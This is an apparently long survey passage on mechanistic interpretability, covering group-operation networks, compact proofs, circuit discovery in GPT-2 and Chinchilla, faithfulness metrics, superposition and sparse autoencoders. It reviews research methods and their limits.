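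*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argues that a general version of the same algorithm applies to finite groups. Any finite group has representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For clock arithmetic, the matrices are rotations. In this account, the network turns its two inputs into matrices, multiplies them and compares the product with each possible answer.

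*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. It found that neurons sort the rearrangements into blocks called cosets. For example, one coset contains all the rearrangements that move the first object to the third place. Each neuron helps rule some cosets in or out.

Chughtai and colleagues reported that the representation account explained 95 to 99 percent of the variance in the scores for modular addition, but only 46 to 68 percent for the rotations and reflections of a 59-sided polygon.

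Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described real properties of single neurons without explaining how the neurons work together. In their account, the neurons use a small set of points that the matrices rearrange. For one representation of S<sub>5</sub>, these are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The matrices and the blocks both follow from this arrangement. It also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S<sub>5</sub> much more often than another. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and at least 100 for the rare one.

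### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Ablations had not settled this dispute. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with a series of interventions, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm, the results also favored the coset account. An intervention can refute an explanation, but an explanation's passing the test may be only weak evidence for it.

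Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed a stricter test of explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of how it works. Someone who does understand it should be able to prove a similar result with less computation. An explanation is therefore better if it allows a shorter proof, and if the accuracy that proof guarantees is closer to the true accuracy. They tried this on small attention-only transformers that pick the largest of several numbers.

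Wu and colleagues applied the test to 100 networks trained on S<sub>5</sub>. For each network they built an idealised copy that follows their explanation exactly. The copy is symmetric, so checking one pair of inputs shows the margin by which it favours the correct answer on all 14,400 pairs. They then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the copy's. Wherever that difference is smaller than the margin, the real network must also be correct.

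The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks and gave no guarantee for about half. Many of the networks without a guarantee departed from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. All 100 networks showed the patterns that the two earlier teams had reported, so without the proofs the new explanation might have seemed to cover them all. A proof based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any network.

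A weak guarantee does not show that an explanation is false, since whoever writes the proof may have been too pessimistic about the parts they could not explain. Yip and colleagues could prove only that the error in their area calculation was at most 48 to 70 percent, when the true error was 3 to 5 percent. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors compound, because a proof has to assume the worst about each one. Strong guarantees would be harder to prove for larger networks. People have so far had to write the proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck.

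### What carries over to natural data

The modular addition network is strong evidence that a trained network can, in principle, be understood. Its algorithm uses sines and cosines, and it emerged in training without anyone designing it or building those functions in. Researchers can now explain most of the steps from the embedding to the answer, including the MLP layer.

Nanda and colleagues had advantages that researchers studying a language model do not. Their task has an exact definition, so they knew what a correct explanation had to achieve, and they could run the network on every possible input. The mathematics of the task also suggested which parts to look for. Fourier transforms are a standard tool for anything that repeats in a cycle, but nobody has an equivalent tool for a question about Dallas. They add that their network solves its task with a single circuit, that the analysis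 took a lot of manual work, and that larger models have more and bigger circuits. A model trained on text can also do arithmetic differently. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, one path works out the last digit while another estimates the size of the answer.

Even for groups, researchers cannot yet predict exactly what a network will learn. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory of training to arbitrary finite groups. But the representations a network ends up using vary with its random starting weights, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists predicting them as an open problem. This variation could matter in practice, because two networks that do equally well in training can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs if they learned different algorithms.

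Nanda and colleagues had unusually clean evidence from weights, activations and ablations for a network with 512 neurons, yet other researchers were still revising the account three years later. An explanation of a language model that rests on a few ablations and explains much less of the variance is likely to need more revision.

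## Circuits for a single behaviour in a language model

Researchers could try to explain all of the modular addition network because it does only one thing. A language model does too many things for that, so circuit researchers pick one narrow behaviour and look for the parts of the model that produce it.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left. GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters, in 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Its circuit for this task became the most studied in any language model, and researchers still use the task as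 a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

### Finding a circuit by intervention

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workflow. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a number that measures it. They decide how finely to divide the model, for example into attention heads and MLP layers or into single neurons. Then they run patching experiments to remove every component and connection that the behaviour doesn't need, often revising their earlier choices.

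Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and the model scored the correct name higher 99.3 percent of the time.

Each sentence had a partner with the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". The partner still calls for a name, but no name occurs twice to indicate which one. Copying a head's activation from the partner into the original run removes the head's information about the repeated name and keeps most of the rest. If the logit difference then falls, that information mattered.

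Ordinary activation patching has a drawback here, because changing an early head also changes every later head that reads from it. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which isolates one head's direct influence on another component:

1. Run the model on both sentences and store every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again with the chosen head's output taken from the partner and all other heads held at their original outputs. Record what the receiving component would now get as input.
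3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only that input, and measure the logit difference.

### The indirect-object circuit

The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. The table lists what they found in roughly the order the model uses it, with each head's layer and number counted from zero.

| Kind of head | Heads | Acts at | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Records that the token before it was "John" |
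| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attends to "went" and sends a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Collects the signal and turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
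| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

The researchers found the name movers first because these heads raised the logit difference most directly. To check that the heads copy names, they passed the model's early representation of many names through each head's output-value product. For the name movers, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

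Wang and colleagues then used path patching into the name movers' queries to find the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject). To test whether these heads pass on a name to avoid or a position to avoid, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. When the output carried the right name but the wrong position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". When the position was right and the name was random, it fell only to 2.45. The heads therefore mostly pass on the position of the repeated name. The duplicate-token and induction heads supply most of this position information. The researchers did not work out how induction heads, which normally help with copying, produce it.

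Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they removed all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Backup heads had started to copy the name, and one of the negative name movers had even begun to support the correct answer. The researchers suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this. Whatever the cause, a component can produce most of a behaviour in normal use and still look dispensable when removed.

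### How good is the explanation?

Wang and colleagues set three standards for the circuit. The first was faithfulness. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over partner sentences built from the same template, and the logit difference fell by 0.46. The circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance.

A faithfulness test can miss redundant parts, because if a model runs two copies of a mechanism side by side, a circuit containing only one copy still performs perfectly. The second standard, completeness, requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when researchers remove the same heads from both. They did respond alike when researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole class at a time. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09 between the circuit's logit difference and the model's, nearly as large as the model's entire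 logit difference, and most of those sets had no obvious interpretation.

The third standard was minimality, which requires every head to matter. For each head, the researchers found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value. This low threshold shows how little some heads contribute.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, which made it more faithful than the 26-head circuit. The random completeness tests showed that it was the worse account of the behaviour, though both circuits did badly in the worst-case search.

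The researchers also used this account to make a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating the indirect object should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra mention of John had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

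The explanation covers attention heads but not the MLP layers. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task. The researchers also do not know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. The circuit involves 26 heads for just one kind of sentence. These make up 1.1 percent of the model's combinations of head and token position, but 18 percent of its heads.

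### Automating the search

All of this took a great deal of manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components. Starting at the output and moving towards the input, it replaces what each edge carries with the value from a partner prompt, and deletes the edge for good if

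D(model, circuit without the edge) − D(model, circuit) < τ

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, and τ is a threshold. A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit.

ACDC did best on a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 of the model's approximately 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five component types in the manual circuit.

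ACDC was less reliable elsewhere. It tended to miss the negative name movers except at very low thresholds, because it keeps only what improves performance on the chosen measure. Its results also varied with the measure and the type of ablation. Conmy and colleagues add that the manually identified circuits they checked it against probably contain mistakes. ACDC outputs only a list of connections, so a person still has to work out what each component does.

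AI agents might take over that part too, but the indirect-object circuit is now too well known to test them reliably. An agent that names the right heads may be remembering the literature. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's account of the circuit, which lists the main kinds of head but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. Wang and most of the team were at Redwood Research.

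### Multiple-choice answers in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same methods on Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small, with 80 layers of 64 heads. They studied only one part of how it answers multiple-choice questions, namely how it picks the matching letter once it has identified the right answer. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 percent when it had to give the letter, no better than chance, while the large model scored 68 percent.

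The methods scaled well at first. Of more than 5,000 components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80 percent of the direct positive effect on the correct letter. When the researchers replaced the activations of those 45 with activations from a question with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that answer's letter. Some of the heads, called correct-letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the correct label and copy it. Earlier heads, called content gatherers, bring information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt, where the correct-letter heads use it to choose a label.

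Explaining how the correct-letter heads recognise the label was harder. The researchers could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without loss, and guessed that these encode "the Nth item in a list". If so, the compressed heads should work with any labels. They still worked when the punctuation changed, but with random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D, they recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Testing numbered answers was not very informative, because Chinchilla itself did badly on them. The heads therefore use some general information and some that seems specific to the letters A to D.

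Lieberum and colleagues could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, though they suspected later parts of the model might be correcting for overconfidence. They treated each MLP layer as a single block and did not study how Chinchilla determines which answer is correct. The study is therefore good evidence that researchers can locate important components in a large model, but weaker evidence that they can say what those components compute, even for a task as mechanical as choosing a letter.

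### What a faithfulness score measures

The 87 percent score for the indirect-object circuit depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small, reasonable changes in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from a single partner sentence instead of an average. It also fell when they ablated at every token position. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of specific connections but tested it by removing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead, which matches the description better, the median score rose well above 100 percent, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

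The circuit's score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 percent if we average first. If we instead calculate a percentage for each prompt, we get 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower figure for their circuit too. As the example shows, a good average can hide poor matches on individual prompts. On real prompts, individual scores varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

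Other circuits have the same problem. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 0.07 and 3.48 for circuits built from learned features, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit must perform, not that circuits are arbitrary. Setting activations to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever supplies it. Replacing them with an average over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. A mismatch between ablations explains one of ACDC's apparent failures. On tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, ACDC seemed to miss parts of the correct circuit, but the answer key was based on zero ablation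 and ACDC had used activations from other prompts. With a matching key, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly.

### Formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict statistical tests to six published circuits. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about half the time. In the independence test, the performance of the model without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's performance. In the minimality test, every edge in the circuit should matter more than edges from a randomly added path.

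| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from a real language model failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. But both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges, which would be very unlikely if they were made up of the wrong parts.

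These tests are strict, since a circuit can fail the equivalence test by being slightly but consistently worse than the model. But a pass can be weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data count against it, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests would miss a real difference. The indirect-object circuit is best read as a good approximation that includes some unnecessary parts and omits some that the model uses.

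### Several circuits for one behaviour

A more basic objection is that more than one explanation may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is on when exactly one input is on. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

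Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not produce a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues tried two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly under intervention. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one circuit.

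How much this matters for language models is uncertain. The count includes any subnetwork that gives the right answers by itself, whether or not the full network relies on it. A stricter test would also check whether the excluded parts make a difference, as Wang and colleagues' completeness standard does, and Méloux and colleagues suggest moving toward such a test. They also found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, up to about four. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, so it may also allow fewer explanations. But nobody has shown that the problem disappears at scale, and the same search found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

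Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique. An explanation that correctly predicts what happens when someone edits the model is useful even if a rival explanation does equally well. This seems right for repairing a model, but it is less reassuring if the aim is to know what the model will do in an untested situation.

### When patching misleads

Researchers often look for a single direction in a component that carries a piece of information, such as which of the two names came first. They can patch along that direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this patching can appear to work even when the model doesn't use the direction.

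Their example is a network with one input x and three hidden units, h<sub>1</sub> = x, h<sub>2</sub> = 0 and h<sub>3</sub> = x. The output is 2h<sub>2</sub> + h<sub>3</sub>, which equals x. The signal travels through h<sub>3</sub>, because h<sub>1</sub> varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and h<sub>2</sub> is connected to the output but is always zero.

Running the network on 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and running it on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). A researcher then patches the activation from the second run into the first, but only along the direction that mixes h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> equally. The patch splits the difference of 4 in h<sub>1</sub> equally between the two units, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The researcher would conclude that this direction carries x, but the patch changed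 the output through a route that the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the indirect-object task. They studied an MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. Patching in the layer's whole activation from a sentence with the names swapped raised the logit difference by 8 percent instead of pushing the model towards the wrong name. But patching only along a direction found by distributed alignment search, which uses training to find the direction with the desired effect, cut the logit difference by 46.7 percent. When the researchers removed the part of that direction with no connection to the layer's output, the effect shrank to 13.5 percent. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent.

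Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, object to this check in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that it also rejects h<sub>3</sub>, the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine. If we remove the part of h<sub>3</sub> that cannot affect the output and patch along the rest, the output moves from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues argue that the so-called illusions simply reflect how networks spread information over many units. They also note that patching the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything.

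Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the last point. They argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. The reply is correct about the toy network, where Makelov and colleagues themselves call the labels artificial. The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss. If the MLP layer normally carried the position of the names, patching all of it should have had at least some of the effect of patching one direction. The layer could contain two signals that always cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues expect to find directions like this one in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components, and so much hidden cancellation seems unlikely. Patching the whole component as well is an easy precaution.

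### A common benchmark

Researchers measured circuits in so many ways that they could not easily tell whether a new method improved on an old one. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixed the tasks, the partner prompts and the measures. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, and answering simple multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Private test sets make it harder to tune a method to the answers.

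For a circuit C in a model N, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. It calculates f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and summarises the results in two ways. One score rewards high values of f, which suits someone looking for the parts that help performance. The other penalises any distance from 1, so a circuit that outperforms the model loses points for leaving out the parts that hold the model back. Many earlier studies had mixed up these two aims.

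The methods that found circuits best were attribution methods, which use gradients to estimate the effect of patching many edges at once, and mask-optimisation methods, which learn which edges to keep. Mueller and colleagues take the clear differences between methods as a sign of real progress. However, they cannot say how close the best methods come to the true circuit in an ordinary model, because nobody knows that circuit. As a partial check, they trained one model to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task.

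The benchmark also ranks methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of a name. Distributed alignment search came first, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. The comparison favours distributed alignment search in one respect, because it trains on the variable the researcher has specified, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without that information. Distributed alignment search is therefore a good way to test a hypothesis about a model, but it requires the researcher to have one already.

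## What to count as a basic part: neurons or learned features

Researchers must choose a circuit's parts before they can draw it. If each part does several unrelated things, the diagram can pass every test of faithfulness and still be nearly unreadable. For years most researchers believed that single neurons had this problem, and they worked hard to find better units. In 2026 several groups argued for reconsidering neurons as the basic parts.

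### Cats, cars and dogs in InceptionV1

Doubts about treating neurons as the basic parts began with 4e:55, an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A neuron like this undermines reading algorithms from weights. If a later neuron has a large positive weight from 4e:55, we can't tell from the weight whether cats, cars or both count as evidence for what the later neuron detects.

Olah and colleagues also found a circuit that seemed to show how such neurons arise. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars. Its strongest inputs come from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, and its weights are strongest for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. This circuit is as clear as any in the work on curves. In the next layer, however, the car signal goes mainly into a set of neurons that looked like dog detectors, so the network apparently no longer has a clean car feature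 there.

In 2020, *Zoom In* proposed that a network saves neurons by having some respond to both cars and dogs. A car and a dog seldom appear in the same place in a photograph, so such a neuron causes little confusion. Later layers could detect a car from the particular combination of "dog" neurons that fired. The network would then have more neurons for other tasks, such as distinguishing the hundred or so kinds of dog it had to classify. The paper called this superposition.

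### Five features in two dimensions

In 2022, Elhage and others at Anthropic built toy models in which they could watch superposition form. The input x is a list of made-up features, each of them usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(W<sup>T</sup> h + b)

Training minimises the sum of I<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup> over the features, where I<sub>i</sub> is the importance of feature i. Each column of W is the direction in which h stores one feature. If h has two entries, it can store two features at right angles without either affecting the reading of the other. If it stores more, their directions must overlap, and each active feature then changes the readings of others, which is called interference.

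With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model stored depended on how often they were zero. When all five were always active, the model stored only the two most important. When each was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

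A pentagon with simplified weights shows what the model gains and loses. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so a feature with value 1 adds cos 72° = 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 removes that leak. The other two corners are 144° away, where the cosine is −0.81, and the ReLU turns negative readings into zero. The model's output is then:

| Features that are on | Reads 1 | Reads 2 | Reads 3 | Reads 4 | Reads 5 |
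|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the model's output omits both features that are present and includes one that is absent. Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often this happens. If each feature is independently on 10 percent of the time, two or more are on together in about 8 percent of inputs. If each is on 1 percent of the time, this happens in about one input in a thousand, and storing three extra features adds very little error.

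The toy models show that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse, but not how much of it a large network has, or where. The vector h has no activation function of its own, so it resembles a transformer's residual stream more than a layer of neurons. In another toy model, however, the same group trained a layer of ReLU neurons to compute absolute values for more inputs than the layer had neurons.

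Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists others, the simplest of which is a rotation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, one stored as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both features, so it looks polysemantic. But the layer has no more features than neurons, and the two directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not enough to show superposition. People in the field often treated polysemanticity and superposition as the same, which matters for the later dispute.

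### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network really does store features as overlapping directions, a list of its neurons is the wrong list of parts, and researchers need some way to recover the directions. The usual tool since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and save the activations x from one place in it, such as the residual stream after a middle layer.
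2. Train the SAE to rewrite each x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.
3. For each direction, collect the passages on which it is most active, and have a person or a language model describe what they have in common.
4. Strengthen or remove the direction in the original model and see whether the output changes as the description would suggest.

The second step uses an encoder and a decoder:

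f = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>(x − b<sub>pre</sub>) + b<sub>enc</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub> f + b<sub>pre</sub>

Each entry of f is the strength of one learned feature, and the matching column of W<sub>dec</sub> is that feature's direction. There are many more entries in f than in x, often eight or more times as many. In the standard version, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> |f<sub>i</sub>|

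The first term is smaller when the reconstruction is more accurate. The second, called the L1 penalty, grows with the activation of each feature, so training pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. (The columns of W<sub>dec</sub> must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.) A larger λ gives sparser features and a worse reconstruction. Later versions replace the penalty or the ReLU. TopK, for example, keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the others to zero.

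This loss does not measure whether the learned features are meaningful. Researchers hope that if the network built its activations by adding up a few sparse features, the lowest-loss way to rewrite them will use those same features.

### From a one-layer model to Claude

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) tried this on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Its SAEs found features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of encoding data as text. A rater scored neurons and features, on a scale up to 14, by how clearly and specifically each could be explained. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. This comparison did a lot to persuade people that learned features were the better units.

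In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Some features responded to the same thing in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. There were also features for code errors, flattery and deception, which made the method look promising for safety.

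The reconstructions explained roughly two thirds of the variance in the activations, so they missed a good deal of the model's state. About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary never became active. Claude could name every borough of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. Failing to find a concept in an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

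Gorton applied SAEs to InceptionV1 the same year. Besides finding the missing curve detectors, Gorton found that SAEs could split some polysemantic neurons into features closer to having one meaning each. This was encouraging for the original project, which had largely stalled because of polysemantic neurons, but the work covered only early vision, where that project's team already understood most of the neurons.

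### What went wrong with learned features

One problem is that the features depend on the size of the dictionary. In the one-layer model, a small SAE had a single feature for base64. A larger SAE had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It is harmless if features form a hierarchy that can be examined at any level of detail, but it leaves the question of how many features the layer has without an answer.

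Absorption is a worse problem. David Chanin and colleagues reported in 2024 that an SAE feature for words starting with S would fire on nearly all such words but not on an obvious one, such as "short". A separate feature for the word "short" also encoded its first letter. The L1 penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, s for "starts with S" and d for everything else about the word. An SAE that uses both directions has an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. An SAE with a single unit direction halfway between them needs it at a strength of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training pushes the SAE toward the second solution, and the S feature acquires an exception that nobody would guess from its description.

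Potts raises a related problem in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a set of annotations to Potts's own song mocking both SAEs and their rivals. Even an SAE with no reconstruction error and a fixed level of sparsity may not have found the only possible set of features. The penalty depends only on the total of f, so it can be the same whether a concept is held in one entry or split among several. Potts concludes that insisting on more sparsity makes the features look more interpretable but makes the SAE less trustworthy as a picture of the model.

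Researchers usually judged SAEs by reconstruction error and by how well a language model could explain the features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that, across a wide range of Pythia model sizes, SAEs trained on transformers with random weights often scored about as well on both measures as SAEs trained on the real models. One plausible reason is that text has structure of its own. A random network still gives different tokens different vectors, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word, and a language model can describe it correctly, even though the feature doesn't reflect anything the network learned in training. The paper recommends routinely comparing SAE features of trained models with a random baseline, which few earlier studies had done. It does not conclude that those features are illusory.

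Practical results changed people's minds about SAEs. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had trained a large public collection of SAEs, tried to use them to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared them with a linear probe, a single weighted sum of the raw activations fitted to labelled examples. The linear probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of jailbreak absent from its training data. Probes restricted to a handful of SAE features did noticeably worse on those jailbreaks. The team announced that it would give SAEs a lower priority. SAEs also did worse than simple baselines at steering a model's behaviour on AxBench, a benchmark that Potts helped to create, although a later paper disputes this.

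These tests favour methods that are given the concept to look for. Defenders of SAEs have always said that their advantage is discovery, since nobody has to name the concept first. Potts doubts this as well, because the dictionary has a fixed size, no one has shown that it reliably picks up a model's most important concepts, and a new search requires retraining. Potts estimates that the computation to train DeepMind's collection of SAEs would cost between $210,000 and $350,000, enough to train a vast number of small probes.

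According to Potts, people treated "interpretability" and "SAEs" as synonyms from 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025. Potts finds both the rush to adopt SAEs and the rush to abandon them hard to justify. Little evidence supported the early enthusiasm, and people largely discounted negative results until insiders reported them. In March 2025 Anthropic also switched to transcoders, a related method that its attribution graphs use.

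### Building a network that is easier to read

Another response is to train a new network whose parts are simple from the start. OpenAI did this in 2025, in the work that produced the quotation-mark circuit, by forcing nearly all the weights to zero. This discourages superposition, because a feature spread over many neurons needs many connections to write and read it.

The resulting circuits were much smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error, and many of their neurons corresponded to natural concepts. For a model of a given size, zeroing more weights made it more interpretable but less capable. Making the model larger improved both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is several orders of magnitude smaller than the models people use. Training sparse models also takes far more computation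 than training ordinary ones. The researchers have begun trying to link sparse models to existing dense ones, which they would need to do before the method could explain those dense models.

### A hundred neurons for subject and verb

While others looked for replacements for neurons, few researchers checked how badly neurons performed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two and found that earlier studies had put neurons at a disadvantage.

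The handicap came from treating the entries of an MLP layer's output vector as its neurons, as earlier comparisons had done. The layer first computes one activation per neuron, then multiplies these activations by a matrix to produce the vector it adds to the residual stream. Each entry of that vector mixes every neuron in the layer, and there is no reason to expect it to mean anything on its own. The activations before the matrix are different because the activation function acts on each one separately, which is the reason Olah gave for expecting features to line up with neurons.

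Arora and colleagues, most of them at Transluce, tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and given "The parent" it should prefer "is". Harder versions put another noun in the way, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each neuron v, the researchers estimated how much the change from one sentence x′ to the other sentence x mattered through that neuron:

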